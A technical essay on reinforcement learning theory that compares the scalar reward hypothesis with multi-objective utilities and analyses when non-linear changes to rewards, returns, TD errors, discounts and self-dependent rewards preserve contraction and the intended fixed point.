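In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a scalar reward. In passages that Vamplew and colleagues quote, they wrote that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. They also described multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solution does not usually generalise.

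Vamplew and colleagues reversed the last point. A scalar is a list of length one, so methods for lists also handle scalars, but not the reverse. They added that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change. They also drew on biology, where animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and the weight of each depends on the situation. On safety, they compared Silver and colleagues' imagined agent, which becomes intelligent by collecting round pebbles, to the thought experiment of a machine that consumes all the world's resources to make paperclips.

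Having many drives does not rule out a scalar reward. As *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* points out, a fixed function can combine the drives, and the state can include the context that determines their weights. Vamplew and colleagues are right that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order over all randomised policies. But a large enough weight on the first objective gives the same ranking over finitely many deterministic policies.

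Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examined an older claim by Richard Sutton, which is about goals and not about intelligence. According to this reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. They described a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and proved that a scalar Markov reward can express the preference exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

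1. Completeness: any two options are comparable, though they may be equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the order, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that step.

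The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. The fifth produces a Bellman equation for the utility of a history h:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The discount factor can differ from step to step here, so the result covers more goals than a fixed γ would.

Under SER, using the smaller of two returns as the utility violates independence. Guaranteed returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, because both score 0. Independence requires them to stay equally good when each is mixed half and half with (0, 10), but the first mixture averages (5, 5) and scores 5, while the second still scores 0. Under ESR, the utility is averaged over runs, which satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. The one-step histories (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0. After a first step that earned (1, 0), the totals are (2, 0) and (1, 1), which score 0 and 1, so the difference in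 score grows from 0 to 1, and multiplying by a factor γ(t) cannot produce that change.

Bowling and colleagues showed that maximising one return subject to a limit on another can also violate independence and continuity. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward in their environment, and gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists. One task that cannot be expressed has two states, and any policy that takes a different action in each is acceptable. Bowling and colleagues traced this failure to the fifth axiom.

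Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a scalar reward can express only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allowed people comparing two runs to call them incomparable, and modeled the answers with one utility per objective. They proved that with two or more objectives, no model of the answers that meets their basic requirements has a convex training loss, which makes learning harder.

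Much of the disagreement arises because the four works ask different questions:

| Work | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Can maximising a scalar reward in a rich environment produce intelligence? | Yes, as a hypothesis |
| Vamplew and colleagues | Can a scalar reward handle every trade-off an intelligent agent faces, and is it a safe design? | No to both |
| Bowling and colleagues | Which preferences over histories can a scalar Markov reward express? | Those that satisfy the five axioms |
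| Skalse and Abate | Which rankings of policies by several expected returns can it express in a given MDP? | Linear weightings only |

The theorems contradict the claim that a scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent non-linear trade-offs in general. They do not refute the hypothesis about intelligence, because an agent can become very capable while maximising a reward that matches nobody's utility. None of the theorems addresses the safety argument, which is about good design. Vamplew and colleagues concede that using several objectives would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

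### Adding the past to the state

If a preference satisfies the first four axioms, a scalar reward for it always exists, but the reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues construct it by paying the agent, at each step, the increase in utility that the step brings. For a utility of several returns, the only relevant facts about the past are the returns accumulated so far and the time, which determines how heavily to discount the next reward. If the state includes both, the reward is Markov again:

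reward = u(G so far + γᵗr) − u(G so far)

Here t counts the steps already taken. These increments add up to the utility of the whole run, apart from a constant, so ordinary Q-learning on the enlarged state maximises ESR. In the two-step example, an agent that has received (1, 0) now earns 1 for choosing (0, 1) and nothing for choosing (1, 0) again.

The agent must add up the increments without further discounting, so γ no longer provides the contraction. In runs of at most T steps, the contraction comes from each step bringing the end closer. To measure the distance between two tables, we divide the gap between each pair of corresponding entries by the number of steps left and take the largest result. Applying the Bellman equation once multiplies this distance by at most (T − 1)/T.

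This method needs a much larger table. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1, no discounting and runs of 100 steps, each original state can become about 338,000 states. With discounting, the same rewards in a different order usually give a different total, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Endless runs can produce infinitely many totals, and the theorem for finite tables then applies only if the designer rounds the totals or cuts the runs short.

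Enlarging the state does not help with SER, because the utility of an average is not itself an average over runs. Bowling and colleagues also propose the enlarged state for an agent that is penalized for the variance of its return. The enlarged state makes the best policy expressible, but variance penalties also violate independence, so no scalar reward reproduces the whole ranking.

### Bellman equations for sets

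For SER, dynamic programming can work with all achievable values at once. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues did this in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (November 2026). They defined 𝕍 as the set of value functions of all randomised policies that depend only on the current state and the time, where each value is a list of expected discounted costs. Their Bellman operation takes a set of value functions, puts every possible first decision in front of each and collects the results. They proved that this operation leaves 𝕍 unchanged and that 𝕍 is the largest set with this property.

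Unlike the scalar Bellman equation, the equation for sets has solutions other than 𝕍. One is the empty set, and another is the set of values of all policies that eventually take one particular action forever, since an extra first decision does not change what happens in the long run. The operator is still a contraction if we consider only closed, bounded, non-empty sets and define the distance between two sets as the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set. Each application then multiplies the distance by at most γ, so repeated application approaches 𝕍 from any such starting set.

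The set has to consist of whole value functions, each giving a list of costs for every starting state. Feinstein and colleagues give an example with two states, in which actions do not affect the transitions. The left action costs (1, 0) and the right action costs (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, always going left costs (10, 0) from either state, and always going right costs (0, 10). But no policy of the kind they consider achieves (10, 0) from the first state and (0, 10) from the second. Such a policy would have to go left at every later step if it started in the first state and right if it started in the second, even in the same state at the same time. The lists achievable from each individual state do satisfy their own Bellman recursion.

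Once 𝕍 is known, a designer can apply any utility of expected costs to it. But the equation involves the transition probabilities, and the paper presents it only as a foundation for learning algorithms. The final search doesn't always have to cover the whole set. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that some mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies is optimal when there are K long-run average costs and the utility strictly improves whenever one cost falls and the others stay the same.

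### Max-min as a search over weights

Maximising the smallest expected return is non-linear, but it has enough structure to make use of ordinary value iteration. Park and colleagues described each policy by its discounted visit counts. Each expected return is linear in these counts, so the max-min problem is a linear programme. Its dual turns the problem into a search over weights:

maximum over π of minₖ Jₖ(π) = minimum over w of L(w)

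The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1, and L(w) is the best expected return for the scalar reward w·r. For fixed weights, computing L(w) is an ordinary problem with one reward, so the contraction argument applies. Park and colleagues proved that L is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights, so any local minimum found by the outer search over weights is a global minimum. But the scalar reward changes as the search updates the weights, and the standard theorems cover only the inner problem of computing L(w) for fixed weights.

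Even with the right weights, an agent can follow the wrong policy. In their example, the single state has three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, L(w) is the largest of 30w, 30(1 − w) and 10. It is smallest at w = 1/2, where it equals 15, the correct max-min value. But the first two actions tie at these weights, and an agent that always takes one of them earns (30, 0) or (0, 30), so its smaller return is 0. The optimal policy takes each of them half the time and earns (15, 15).

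Park and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for randomness, proportional to the policy's entropy, to the objective. Each set of weights then has a unique best policy. With a bonus coefficient of 0.1, the agent in the example takes each of the first two actions with a probability of about 0.498, and both returns are about 14.98. A smaller coefficient brings the returns closer to 15.

The same worst-case utility appears in robust decision-making, where each return belongs to a different possible model of the environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats these problems as a form of multi-objective learning.

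### Gradients of concave utilities

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly and do not need a Bellman equation for the utility. By the chain rule, the gradient of a smooth utility f of the expected returns is

∇f(J) = Σₘ ∂ₘf(J) ∇Jₘ

At any moment, this is an ordinary policy gradient for a weighted sum of rewards. The weights ∂ₘf(J) change as the returns change. Skalse and Abate suggested this approach for any differentiable utility.

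The weights depend on the true expected returns, which the agent has to estimate from sampled runs, and putting noisy estimates into a non-linear function biases the result. For example, a common fairness utility is ln J₁ + ln J₂, which gives the first objective a weight of 1/J₁. If J₁ = 5 and individual runs return 2 or 8 with equal probability, the correct weight is 0.2. A single run gives an estimate of 1/2 or 1/8, which averages 0.3125. If the agent averages two runs before taking the reciprocal, the mean weight is still 0.256. Averaging the weights from many repetitions reduces the noise but does not remove this bias.

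In March 2026, Ganesh and Aggarwal calculated how much this bias increases the amount of data needed. If the derivatives of f change at most in proportion to changes in the returns, the bias after averaging B runs can be as large as order 1/√B. Earlier methods therefore needed about ε⁻² runs per update and about ε⁻⁴ in total to come within ε of the best utility, while standard reinforcement learning needs about ε⁻² in total. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, those totals are 100 million and 10,000 runs.

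Their algorithm reaches the ε⁻² rate by simulating large batches with few runs on average. It draws a random level q with probability 2⁻ᵠ and samples 2ᵠ runs. It computes the weights once from all of these runs and once from the first half, multiplies the difference by 2ᵠ, and adds the result to the estimate from a single run. Because the factor 2ᵠ cancels the probability of drawing level q, this sum equals, on average, the estimate from the largest batch allowed. Each level adds only one run to the average number sampled, so an estimate with the same bias as a full batch of 1,024 takes about ten runs on average.

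If f has a further degree of smoothness, the leading part of the bias cancels by itself and the rest shrinks as 1/B. A standard natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy, then reaches the same rate without the random levels. The fairness utility is smooth enough as long as all expected returns stay above some fixed positive number.

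Both results apply to SER and require a concave utility with smooth derivatives. A utility equal to the smaller of two returns is concave, but its derivatives jump where the returns are equal, which is often where the best policy lies. A designer can replace it with a smooth approximation, but the guarantee then holds for the approximation rather than the original utility.

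## Non-linear changes to rewards, returns and prediction errors

An agent with only one reward may still use it non-linearly. Designers do this to keep learning stable by clipping large rewards, to make agents avoid risk, or to compress values so that a network can represent them more easily. The consequences depend on which quantity they transform. In Q-learning's update, this can be the reward r, the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), or the whole TD error. Designers can also transform the return of a complete run, which doesn't appear in the update.

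A choice between a certain 40 and a gamble that pays 0 or 100 with equal probability illustrates all four. The gamble pays more on average, at 50.

### Changing each reward

Clipping replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. After clipping, the gamble has an average reward of 0.5 and the certain reward is 1, so the agent prefers the certain reward even though the gamble has the higher average without clipping.

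The convergence theorems still hold because the clipped reward is also a fixed reward. It cancels when two tables are compared in the tabular proof, and it changes only the constant b in linear TD learning. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) point out in *General non-linear Bellman equations* that the standard results carry over to any bounded transformation of the reward. The agent learns correct values for the transformed reward, but the best policy for that reward may differ from the best policy for the original reward.

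Clipping became common with DQN. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) write in *Observe and Look Further* that DQN's designers clipped rewards because high-variance targets could make the network diverge. The paper illustrates the drawback with a one-throw bowling game, in which an agent with clipped rewards cannot tell one pin from ten. After clipping, a throw that hits all ten pins half the time and otherwise misses has a lower expected reward than one that always hits a single pin. Clipping does no harm if, for example, the only rewards are 0 and 5, because it then just divides them by 5.

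Van Hasselt and colleagues used a reward transformation to imitate human attitudes to delay. Some people prefer $1 now to $2 in a week, but $2 in 20 weeks to $1 in 19 weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, can reproduce this reversal. For an agent with an ordinary discount factor, they proposed the transformation

g(R) = r e^(η(R/r − 1)), with η = −(ln γ)/k

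The agent then prefers a single later reward R to an immediate r exactly when R/r exceeds 1 + kt, as under hyperbolic discounting. But this agreement holds only for comparisons with the reference amount r, available now. The transformation cannot produce the preference reversal, because delaying both rewards by 19 more weeks multiplies both transformed rewards by γ¹⁹ and leaves their order unchanged.

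All of this assumes the transformation stays fixed. Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread, for example, breaks this assumption because it makes the reward change during learning.

### Changing the whole return

Economists model risk aversion with a concave utility of the total outcome. With a square-root utility, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 and the certain payment has a utility of about 6.3. A designer might hope to find a new reward for each state and action whose return equals the utility of the original return.

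Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can express a non-linear utility of the return if γ is at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b positive. A strictly increasing utility preserves this order, so a Markov reward can express it only if the utility is affine, meaning that it rescales and shifts the return. This excludes the exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utilities that economists commonly use.

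Ties between runs explain the result. Suppose both reward functions are rescaled so that their lowest reward is 0 and their highest is 1, and some action has a reward of 0.6 under the first function. If γ is at least 0.5, sequences of zeros and ones can produce every return between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, these sequences are binary expansions. Some run of zeros and ones therefore has a return of 0.6, and it ties with a run that has a reward of 0.6 followed by zeros. The second function has to preserve this tie. It also gives the run of zeros and ones a return of 0.6, so it must give the same action a reward of 0.6.

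Skalse and Abate left open whether the theorem holds without its limit on γ. It fails without some limit. With γ = 0.1, all rewards after the first step add at most about 0.11 to a return, so the first step on which two runs differ decides which ranks higher. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore rank runs in the same order as rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, but neither return is an affine function of the other. The limit hardly matters in practice, because γ is usually at least 0.9.

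The theorem compares all sequences of states and actions, including those that the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped problem, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines all past rewards, and a reward function can express any utility. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a run earns 9 and then 14, for a return of 16. Replacing the rewards with 3 and 2 gives a return of 4, the square root of 16. If the first reward were 0 instead of 9, the 14 would have to be replaced with about 5.3 instead of 2. In a tree, the two cases lead to different states, so the reward function can treat them differently. Skalse and Abate object that building such a reward function takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that it would not work in another environment.

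Exponential utility does have a recursion of its own, at least without discounting. If W(s) is the expected value of e^(βG), then

W(s) = E[e^(βr) W(s′)]

Here the reward multiplies the next estimate, so it enters the matrix A and can determine whether learning is stable. Suppose each step costs 1, and the run ends after each step with a probability of 0.1. A risk-averse agent minimises W, the expected value of e^(β × total cost), which satisfies W = e^β(0.9W + 0.1). With β = 0.1, the coefficient of W on the right is 0.995 and the solution is about 21. With β = 0.2, the coefficient is about 1.1, the expectation is infinite and the estimates grow without limit. No fixed reward could have this effect in ordinary TD learning.

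Discounting breaks the recursion, because the average of a power is not the power of the average. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) notes that algorithms in practice use W(s′)^γ instead. On the scale V = (ln W)/β, this gives

V(s) = (1/β) ln E[e^(β(r + γV(s′)))]

This operation is a contraction with factor γ, but it reapplies the risk adjustment at every step, so it no longer describes the utility of the total return. An agent that learns from samples also has to estimate the logarithm of an average, and an estimate from a single next state is biased.

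*Beyond Expectation* (2026) avoids this average by using the target βr + γ(V(s′) + ln q(s′ | s)), where q is a learned estimate of the transition probability and V is scaled by β. Once q settles, the ln q term acts like part of the reward, and the target again depends on V only through γV(s′). But this term also changes the solution. If two next states are equally likely and equally good, the exact risk adjustment is zero, whereas ln q is about −0.69. The paper bounds the resulting error, along with the errors of the model and the value estimate. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation*, a 2025 paper on risk-sensitive costs, adjusts the policy directly by gradient steps.

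### Changing the bootstrapped target

Pohlen and colleagues wanted to avoid clipping but keep the numbers small. Their agent stores h(value) instead of the value, where

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx, with ε = 0.01

This turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. To compute a target, the agent converts the next state's estimate back to the original scale, adds the reward, and applies h again. The transformed Bellman operator is

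(TₕQ)(s, a) = E[h(r + γ maxₐ′ h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))]

In a deterministic problem, there is nothing to average, so Tₕ applies h⁻¹, then the ordinary Bellman operator T, then h. Over repeated applications, each h cancels the h⁻¹ that follows it, so k applications give h(Tᵏ(h⁻¹(Q))), which approaches h(Q\*) for any γ below 1. Since h is increasing, the best actions stay the same.

When outcomes are random, h is applied before averaging, so the cancellation fails. The gamble scores (0 + 10.05)/2, or about 5.0, while the certain 40 scores about 5.8. The agent therefore values the gamble like a certain 31.6 and chooses the 40, even though the gamble has the higher average return.

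The operator may also stop being a contraction. The slope of h is at most 0.51, which it reaches at zero, and the slope of h⁻¹ is at most 100, which it approaches for very large values. If two tables differ by at most δ, the gap is at most 100δ after applying h⁻¹, 100γδ after discounting, and 51γδ after applying h. The general guarantee therefore requires γ to be below 1/51, or about 0.02. Pohlen and colleagues used γ = 0.999, acknowledged that this exceeds the bound, and left the stochastic case to future work.

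The bound is far too pessimistic when rewards are never negative. If x is the next state's value on the original scale, a small change in its stored value changes the target by a factor of

γh′(r + γx)/h′(x)

The factor can be large only if x is large and r + γx is close to zero, which requires a large negative reward. When r and x are non-negative, the factor is at most √γ, so the operator is a contraction even at γ = 0.999, where the factor is at most about 0.9995. The operator then has a unique fixed point, although it still undervalues gambles.

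With large penalties, the transformed equation can have several solutions. Suppose a single state gives a reward of −99 or 220 at each step, with equal probability, and γ = 0.99. The average reward is 60.5, so the true value is 6,050. The transformed equation has three solutions, which correspond to values of about 25, 100 and 6,010. The average update moves estimates towards the first and third and away from the second, so an estimate that starts at zero approaches 25. A state with a constant reward of 1 per step has a value of 100 and would rank higher, although its average reward is about a sixtieth as large.

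*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) presents a way to remove the distortion. With a low discount factor, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions shrinks quickly with distance from the reward. With γ = 0.5, it shrinks about a thousandfold over ten steps. It is hard to represent differences of such varied sizes with an approximate value function, so the method stores logarithms, which make the differences nearly equal.

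To handle randomness, the agent averages on the original scale. It converts its stored estimate back to a value x, moves x a small fraction β of the way towards the sampled target, and then takes the logarithm. The logarithm is almost a straight line over such a short distance, so deviations above and below the mean target nearly cancel. Van Seijen and colleagues proved that the stored estimates converge to the transformed Q\*, even in random environments. The same method works for h. With β = 0.01, the estimate for the gamble settles at about 49.9 instead of 31.6.

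### Changing the TD error

In 2002, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed making agents risk-sensitive by multiplying positive TD errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, with κ between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent averse to risk.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result for tables. They apply an increasing function u to the TD error and require its slope between any two points to be at least ℓ > 0 and at most L. (For Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule with positive κ, ℓ = 1 − κ and L = 1 + κ.) The average update then corresponds to the operation

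H(Q)(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c E[u(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))]

where c is a positive constant no larger than 1 or 1/L.

Now take two tables whose entries differ by at most δ. For each possible outcome, the difference between the two values of u is some slope ξ between ℓ and L times the difference between the two TD errors. The reward cancels in that difference. The old entries contribute at most (1 − cE[ξ])δ to the gap, and the next state's estimates contribute at most cγE[ξ]δ. Together,

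|H(Q₁)(s, a) − H(Q₂)(s, a)| ≤ (1 − c(1 − γ)E[ξ])δ ≤ (1 − c(1 − γ)ℓ)δ

The upper limit L keeps 1 − cE[ξ] from being negative, so that updates do not overshoot, and also limits the noise. The lower limit ℓ ensures that the gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion. With κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and c = 2/3, the contraction factor is about 0.967. Under the usual conditions on step sizes and visits, the table converges with probability 1.

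The limit m is the value at which the transformed errors average zero. For the gamble, (1 − κ)(100 − m) = (1 + κ)m, so m = 50(1 − κ). With κ = 0.5, the gamble has value 25, so the agent takes the certain 40, as intended.

However, this value also depends on when the agent learns the outcome, so it is not a utility of the total return. Suppose a payment of 100 requires two heads in a row, and ignore discounting. If the agent sees both tosses at once, the gamble's value under the rule with κ = 0.5 is 10. If it sees them one after the other, the value is 25 after a first head and 6.25 before either toss. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule has no formal link to exponential utility, and proposes a different TD rule to provide one.

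Many natural functions violate the slope limits. An exponential, for example, becomes arbitrarily steep on one side and flat on the other. Shen and colleagues showed that, if rewards are bounded, changing u for errors above a certain size does not change the solution. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), errors at the solution lie between −20 and 20. Changing u outside this range makes the theorem apply, but the slopes within the range still differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷, so the guaranteed progress per step is negligible. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the convergence result to more such functions, including S-shaped ones from psychology.

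Clipping the TD error to the range −1 to 1 violates the lower limit on the slope, which is zero outside that range. Programs often clip implicitly by using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Pohlen and colleagues describe this loss as part of DQN. With a table of values, the gamble then has no unique value. At any estimate from 1 to 99, the clipped errors are +1 and −1, which average zero. If the chance of winning 100 falls to 40 per cent, the estimate settles at 0.67, although the average payment is 40. Clipping leaves the result unchanged only if the errors at the true values lie within the range.

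Learning models may fit human choices better when they transform the TD error than when they transform the reward. Shen and colleagues had 30 people play 80 rounds of an investment game, with three decisions per round, and fitted three learning models to their choices. Compared with ordinary Q-learning, transforming the reward improved a standard measure of fit by 23 points, and transforming the TD error improved it by 500.

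### Gains and features

A state-dependent gain multiplies the TD error by a positive number g(s). With tabular values, this only changes the step size for each state, so the solution stays the same. Shen and colleagues note that u can differ between state-action pairs. The contraction argument still works if the slopes of all these functions stay within the same limits.

When the value estimate is linear in features, a gain has the same effect as changing how often the agent updates each state, which the linear theorem does not allow. For example, suppose an agent in state 1 stays there or moves to state 2 with equal probability, and always returns from state 2 to state 1. The feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, rewards are zero, and γ = 0.9. The average change in θ is 0.35θ in state 1 and −2.2θ in state 2. The agent spends two-thirds of its time in state 1, so the overall average is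 −0.5θ and learning is stable. If a gain multiplies the updates by 4 in state 1 and by 1 in state 2, the average becomes +0.2θ and θ diverges, even though the agent learns from its own behaviour.

Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule can diverge on the same chain. With κ = 0.6 and θ = −1, the estimates are −1 and −2, and the updates are:

| Transition | Share of steps | TD error | Weighted error | Times feature |
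|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | −0.8 | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| 2 to 1 | 1/3 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The average is −0.12, so θ keeps moving further from zero. The extra weight on negative prediction errors amplifies the one transition that pushes θ away from zero. From a positive start, θ converges to zero.

The linear stability proof carries over if the slopes are similar enough. Weighting each transition by its slope ξ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the sufficient condition γ√(L/ℓ) < 1. For κ = 0.6, this requires γ < 0.5.

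Köse and Ruszczyński (2021), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures*, proved convergence with probability 1 for a related method with linear features. Their agent evaluates costs as if unfavourable transitions were more likely than they are. If no transition probability changes by more than a proportion ω, averaging over next states with the changed probabilities can increase the squared norm by at most a factor of 1 + ω. They therefore require γ√(1 + ω) < 1. This allows changes of up to 23 per cent at γ = 0.9, but only about 2 per cent at γ = 0.99.

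Learning can be impractical even when convergence is guaranteed. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) reports that TD methods worked poorly on its test problem because some states had highly random outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) adds structure to the problem by assuming that the risk of each transition is a combination of a few basic risk measures, which makes a linear estimate of Q suitable. It then analyses regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy.

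*Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) studies a linear change to the error, which subtracts a baseline from each update to make learning less sensitive when γ is close to 1. If the baseline is a multiple of the average estimate, every value in a table shifts by the same amount, so the differences between states stay the same. Before this paper analyzed linear features, the theory was complete only for tabular Q-learning.

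### Discounts that vary

A discount factor can also depend on the state or the transition. The tabular proof still works if the factors have an upper bound below 1, which then replaces γ. The proof for linear function approximation also works if the data come from the agent's own policy. The learned values are expected returns under the new discounting, which may not be what the designer wants.

When some transitions have discounts above 1, value estimates can converge with a table but diverge with features. Suppose the agent alternates between two states, with a discount of 1.6 on leaving the first and 0.5 on leaving the second. A full cycle multiplies future values by 0.8, so a table converges. If the only feature is a constant, both states share one estimate, which diverges because the average discount is 1.05.

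Van Hasselt and colleagues let the discount depend on the estimated value itself, with targets of the form r + g(V(s′)). The maximum-norm argument applies if the slope of g lies between zero and some number below 1. (They also allow a slope of 1, which is not enough for a strict contraction.) One of their examples is

g(v) = sign(v)((|v| + 1)^γ − 1)

Its slope is at most γ, so convergence still holds in the tabular case, and it discounts large values more heavily. For a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the value is about 5.1, compared with 10 under ordinary discounting.

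Like h, this function changes choices when outcomes are random. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 1, and another leads with probability 0.1 to a state worth 20 and otherwise ends the run. With γ = 0.5, the first action scores 0.41 and the second 0.36, although the second leads to twice the value on average. When outcomes are certain and both rewards come after the same delay, an increasing g cannot reverse a preference, because it transforms both values in the same way. It therefore cannot explain the choice between $1 and $2 either.

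### Contraction and the fixed point

For a table, the results so far are:

| Change | Contraction | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped reward | yes, with factor γ | values of the clipped reward |
| Target through h, no chance | not always in one step, but repetition converges | h(Q\*) |
| Target through h, chance, no negative rewards | yes, with factor √γ | undervalues gambles |
| Target through h, chance and large penalties | can fail | can have several |
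| TD error through u, slopes between ℓ and L | yes | a risk-adjusted value |
| Clipped TD error | can fail | can be far from the mean, or not unique |
| State-dependent gain | yes | unchanged |
| State-dependent discount, bounded below 1 | yes | values under the new discount |

Non-linearity therefore matters less than whether the changed operator is still a contraction with the intended fixed point. When values are approximated from features, the operator has to be a contraction in a norm under which projection does not increase distances.

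## Rewards that depend on what the agent has learned

In reward feedback, the reward depends on the learner's own parameters, estimates or policy, so it changes as the agent learns. Examples include a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for observations it cannot yet predict, and a language model that grades its own answers. By contrast, clipping or rescaling a reward in a fixed way produces another fixed reward, so the convergence proofs still apply.

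### How feedback enters the matrix A

With a fixed reward, the average TD(0) update is b − Aθ, and the reward appears only in b. Suppose instead that the average reward in state s is r(s) + g(s)·θ, where g(s) contains one coefficient per weight. If the matrix G has the rows g(s), the average update becomes

ΦᵀD(r + Gθ) − Aθ = b − (A − ΦᵀDG)θ

The part of the reward that is linear in θ moves from b into the matrix that determines stability. On-policy data make A positive definite, but A − ΦᵀDG need not be positive definite.

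The one-state example with γ = 0.9 illustrates what can happen when the agent receives a bonus of cV, a multiple of its own estimate V. These calculations are not published theorems.

| Reward | Mean dynamics dV/dt | Result, starting from V = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 0.1V | 1 − 0.2V | settles at 5 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.1V | settles at 10 |
| 1 + 0.05V | 1 − 0.05V | settles at 20 |
| 1 + 0.1V | 1 | grows steadily without limit |
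| 1 + 0.2V | 1 + 0.1V | grows exponentially |

The estimate of 20 is self-consistent because it produces a reward of 2 per step, which has a value of 20. The reward from the environment is still only 1 per step, which has a value of 10.

The growth in the last row can be hard to notice when the step sizes shrink. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate passes 200,000 after 1,000 updates. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it is only about 73 after a billion updates, although it grows without limit.

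Feedback that is weak enough for learning to converge can still change the policy. If the bonus is c times the estimate for the next state, it has the same effect as raising the discount factor from γ to γ + c. An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.08 one step later, since the later reward is worth about 0.97. With c = 0.05, the later reward is worth about 1.03, so the agent prefers to wait.

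### A condition for convergence

For a table, the contraction proof shows how much feedback is safe. Suppose that changing every entry by at most δ changes any reward by at most Lδ. The reward no longer cancels when the proof compares two tables, but it adds at most Lδ to the difference:

|F(Q₁)(s, a) − F(Q₂)(s, a)| ≤ Lδ + γδ = (γ + L)δ

The operation is therefore still a contraction if γ + L < 1. The same condition works for on-policy TD learning with features if L measures the reward's sensitivity in the norm weighted by the stationary distribution. When γ = 0.99, the condition requires the reward to change by less than a hundredth as much as the estimates do.

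The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A reward of 1 − 0.5V has a sensitivity of 0.5, far above the limit of 0.1 for γ = 0.9, yet the one-state estimate settles at about 1.67 because a higher estimate lowers the reward. Positive feedback above the limit can also be harmless. In the earlier two-state chain whose feature is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, a bonus of cV changes A from 0.37 to (2/3)(0.55 − c). Learning is therefore stable up to c = 0.55, although the condition guarantees stability only below 0.1.

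Limiting the size of the reward prevents unbounded growth but does not ensure a unique answer. If the one-state agent's reward is tanh(V), a smooth function that levels off at 1 and −1, the mean dynamics are

dV/dt = tanh(V) − 0.1V

The right-hand side is zero at V = 0 and very close to V = 10 and V = −10. Near zero the equation is approximately dV/dt = 0.9V, so the estimate moves away from zero. It approaches 10 if it starts at 0.01, and −10 if it starts at −0.01. If the rewards also contain symmetric noise and the estimate starts at exactly zero, the noise determines which of the two it approaches. With a weaker reward of 0.05 tanh(V), γ + L is 0.95, and the estimate converges to zero from any starting point.

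### Internal states that the agent can observe

Some rewards that seem to depend on the learner actually depend on a state the designer has left out. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an animal's reward is the reduction of a drive. The drive measures how far the animal's internal state is from its ideal level.

Suppose an animal's ideal water level is 10, its drive is the distance from 10, and its reward is the reduction in drive. Each drink adds 2 to the level. At a level of 4, a drink reduces the drive from 6 to 4, so the reward is 2. At a level of 10, the same drink raises the drive from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2. The reward for drinking changes with experience, but if the state includes the water level, the reward is fixed for each level. The theorem for tables then applies, as long as the animal can observe the level, there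 are finitely many levels, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. If the level is hidden, the state is no longer Markov.

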